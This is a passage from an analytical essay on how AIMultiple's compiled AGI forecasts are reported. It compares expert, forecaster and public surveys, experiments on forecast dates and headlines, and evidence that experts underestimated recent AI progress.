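LEAP's date also isn't directly comparable with those from the older surveys. Its definition of AGI is less demanding than HLMI in most respects, since it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost, yet its date is three years later than the one from 2023. Much of that difference probably comes from the change of question and respondents, rather than from experts becoming more pessimistic.

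The panel is recent, but it could still be wrong. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in tests. Experts who underestimate progress over months may also be placing AGI too late.

A summary can address such doubts by listing each group of forecasters separately, with its date and its weakness. Company leaders see new systems first, but they have money at stake. Academic researchers have less to gain from an early date, but many work on narrow technical problems and have little practice at forecasting. Skilled forecasters have mostly proved themselves on questions that resolve within a few years, and the AGI question may take longer. Readers can then see that the groups disagree and decide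 how much to trust each one. AIMultiple's earlier quick answers came closer to this than its current one does, because they gave separate dates for researchers and entrepreneurs.

### The case for compiling

A list like Dilmegani's is still useful because the surveys are scattered across journals, preprints and company websites, and few readers would find them all. For most surveys, he describes the milestone and links to a source, so a careful reader can discover that Gruetzemacher asked about 99% of paid tasks and that Müller and Bostrom asked about a different milestone. Readers could catch the 2040 mistake partly because he named the survey behind it.

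The surveys also offer good support for his main message, that expected dates have moved closer. AI Impacts asked almost the same HLMI question in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 50% date moved only from 2061 to 2060 between the first two surveys, then fell to 2047 a year later. AI Impacts invited authors from more conferences in 2023, but those from the original two had very similar opinions to the rest, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the drop. The date for automating every occupation also fell by 48 years.

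The change was smaller for particular abilities. Among 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year. Even so, asking the same questions again gives much better evidence of a trend than drawing a line through unrelated surveys, and it doesn't require merging the results.

The Metaculus forecasts on Dilmegani's page have moved later. In May 2025, he reported that Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in 2026 and the first general AI in 2030. In August 2026, his figures for the same two questions were 2028 and 2033. Over roughly the same period, the quick answer at the top of his page moved earlier.

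## What is known about the effect on public impressions

No published study seems to have measured how AIMultiple's figures affect readers' beliefs. Such a study would have to show some people an article like the Daily Mail's and others a more careful version, then ask both groups when they expect AGI and when they think experts expect it. Both questions matter because a reader could be wrong about what experts expect and still be right about when AGI will arrive.

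The available evidence is indirect. Opinion surveys can show whether the public holds the beliefs that articles citing these figures would encourage, but not where people got those beliefs. Experiments can establish cause and effect, but the existing ones used other texts. Research on citation examines how a weak claim gains authority among writers and doesn't measure effects on readers.

### What the public expects, and when

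In August 2026 Anthropic asked US adults and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the adults and 91% of the staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The study surveyed 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary. The adults belonged to an online panel that people choose to join, and the polling firm Morning Consult weighted their answers to match the population. Between 12% and 21% answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the percentages, so the 39% is a share of people who gave an opinion.

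Anthropic's staff know the technology well, but they are not a neutral panel. The LEAP panel allows a better comparison because it puts the same questions to outside experts, superforecasters and the public. One question was when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median answers of 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. Its summary gives AGI dates for experts and superforecasters but not for the public.

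In both surveys, the public expected slower progress than people closer to the subject did. This suggests that news stories had not convinced most people that AI was coming sooner than experts believe. The coverage may still have had a smaller effect, since people might have given even later dates without it.

LEAP also repeated a question about AI's impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25, while the experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The Daily Mail published its story in that period. Few panelists are likely to have read it, and the question concerns impact rather than dates, so this is weak evidence about the effect of AIMultiple's forecasts. The results do suggest that the public's general view of AI changes slowly.

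Long before AIMultiple's total reached 8,590, some Americans expected advanced AI to arrive soon. In a pilot study that the research organization GovAI published in January 2019, the US public gave a median probability of 44% that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2027, and 62% by 2037. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes these forecasts as more optimistic than those of AI experts.

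*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports very different results from a Swedish survey. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited between June and October 2024, 1,026 replied. Only 28.4% believed AI would ever lead to machines able to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and this group tended to think it was more than 20 years away. Yet 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, which would presumably be harder to build. Many respondents probably had no settled view of either milestone. Question format also affects the comparison, because the Swedes had to choose between "will" and "will not" while the Americans could give a probability.

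These surveys cover what people expect from AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports what people think experts expect, although it concerns AI with subjective experience rather than AGI. The public's median guess at the date AI researchers would give was 2035, while researchers' median guess about their own colleagues was 2049.5. This could mean that the public thinks researchers expect such AI sooner than they actually do. But when the question fixed the date and asked for a probability, both groups' median guess was 50%, so the gap may come from the wording.

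### Experiments with dates and headlines

The most relevant experiment is by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, whose 2019 survey is on Dilmegani's list. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read a short text in which experts predicted that "transformative AI" would replace workers in many professions. The date in the text was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth group got no date.

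Earlier forecast dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs or more supportive of policies such as retraining and a universal basic income, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three texts did raise concern about technological unemployment. They hardly changed when people expected their own and others' jobs to be automated, which Menon and Zhang also asked about.

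Only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), UC Merced's news article about the experiment, suggests that people may have found 2060 more believable than imminent disruption. But the article opens by saying that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the 2060 result. It describes the other changes as modest or slight and gives no effect sizes.

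This is evidence against a strong effect from reading one early date, but the participants read a single text, whereas someone who follows AI news may see similar claims every week. Menon and Zhang also did not test how credible people found the experts, and they measured beliefs about jobs rather than beliefs about expert opinion. Someone could accurately remember reading that "experts say 2030" and still not expect to lose their job.

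Other experiments show that what people read about AI and automation can change how concerned they are. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about future catastrophes raised concern about them, but participants still worried more about present harms such as bias and disinformation, as Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports. In older randomized experiments, Arntz and co-authors told people about scientific findings that automation had no net effect on employment. This reduced concern on average, but the response depended on what people already believed about the future of work. Some effects on policy preferences went in opposite directions. None of these experiments varied a forecast date for AGI.

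Headlines may matter more than the text below them. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) gave people newspaper articles with headlines that stressed a secondary point instead of the main one. The headlines affected what readers remembered and inferred, even though they were not plainly false. Live Science's headline, with Amodei's 2026 date, fits this description well. The experiment did not involve forecasts, so the size of any effect on beliefs about AGI is unknown.

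### How repetition creates authority

The best-known study of citation distortion is Steven Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). Greenberg traced the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease called beta amyloid builds up in patients' muscles and injures them. He mapped 242 papers that dealt with the claim and the 675 citations between them.

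Papers with data supporting the claim received most of the citations, and authors largely ignored papers with data against it. Many later papers repeated the claim without adding data, which made the body of supporting evidence look much larger than it was. Some authors also cited a hypothesis as fact.

Some of this applies to AIMultiple. Live Science, the Daily Mail and BB.LV added no forecasts of their own, but someone who saw all three might think that three sources had confirmed the date. Live Science also changed a 50% chance to "by 2040 at the latest", which resembles the change from hypothesis to fact.

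But Greenberg studied specialists who had years to read one another's papers and were choosing between conflicting results. A reporter rewriting another outlet's story in a day is more likely to be hurrying than selecting evidence. The known chain of AIMultiple citations is also far smaller. And Greenberg analyzed papers, so even in medicine the study doesn't show how many readers came to believe the claim.

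### Where readers could go wrong

Some reporters and bloggers have misread the figures in print. The Daily Mail's phrase "8,590 AI experts" suggests that at least one newspaper took the compiled total for something like a poll. The public may make the same mistake, or find 8,590 predictions more convincing than the 170 responses Müller and Bostrom received, but this is conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested it in an experiment that varies the number readers see.

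Readers could also reduce a range to a single date. BB.LV encouraged this by promising an "exact date", and Shimabukuro gave a single date in his story. This evidence again comes from writers rather than ordinary readers. If ordinary readers remember one year, Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that it may not change their own expectations much.

The idea that readers take the earliest forecast as typical has more support, because the headline experiment shows that people can give too much weight to a secondary point placed at the top. The public's guess of 2035 for when researchers expect AI to have subjective experience is also consistent with this idea, but only loosely. Neither result shows that anyone came to believe most experts expected AGI in 2026.

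### Other sources of early dates

Even if many people expected AGI very soon, AIMultiple would not be the obvious cause. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and other company leaders give their own dates in essays and interviews that reach the public independently of AIMultiple. A person who names 2027 might have read Live Science, heard Amodei, or seen a report about Amodei that didn't mention AIMultiple's compilation. Surveys that ask only for a date can't show which of these sources influenced the answer.

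News coverage of AI was also heavy in 2026. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. The blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes how warnings from AI researchers then spread through the BBC, CBS, the Guardian and other outlets. One senior safety researcher had put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) covered the rapid spread of such fears that same week.

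Anthropic happened to have surveys from before and after these events. According to PyTorchKR, Morning Consult repeated the August questions with 7,613 adults on 17–24 September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. This was the largest change on any question, and the samples were large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance. But there was also news in September of a striking advance in AI, an apparent solution to a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. The surveys can't show whether the warnings, the mathematics or something else changed opinion. AIMultiple's page is a less likely explanation, because it had been online since 2017 and the change happened within five weeks.

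Personal experience may matter as well. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. The researchers think this difference in experience helps explain why the two groups expect such different futures while largely agreeing on what AI can do now. That interpretation is reasonable, although people who already believe in AI may also put more effort into using it well.

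By late 2026, "around 2040" was also cautious compared with much of the news. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. A reader who then found an old article with AIMultiple's 2040 date might well have moved their expectation later.

### Whether the experts' dates were too late

An early date that misrepresents a survey can still be a better forecast than the survey's own. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted within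 six months tended to take six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were far off. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. By September 2026 the score was 94%. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years before that date.

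Todd is not a neutral judge. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and picked which forecasts to discuss, including several of Todd's own. But a separate analysis points the same way. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk* covers 38 questions from an earlier forecasting tournament that had been settled by mid-2025, and it too reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. (Both groups still did much better than educated members of the public.)

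So the mistaken 2040 date for the 2023 AI Impacts survey may prove closer to the truth than the survey's actual answer, 2047. That would be luck, and 2040 would still be a false report of what the researchers had said. Surprises in mathematics also don't automatically carry over to HLMI, which includes physical work. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.
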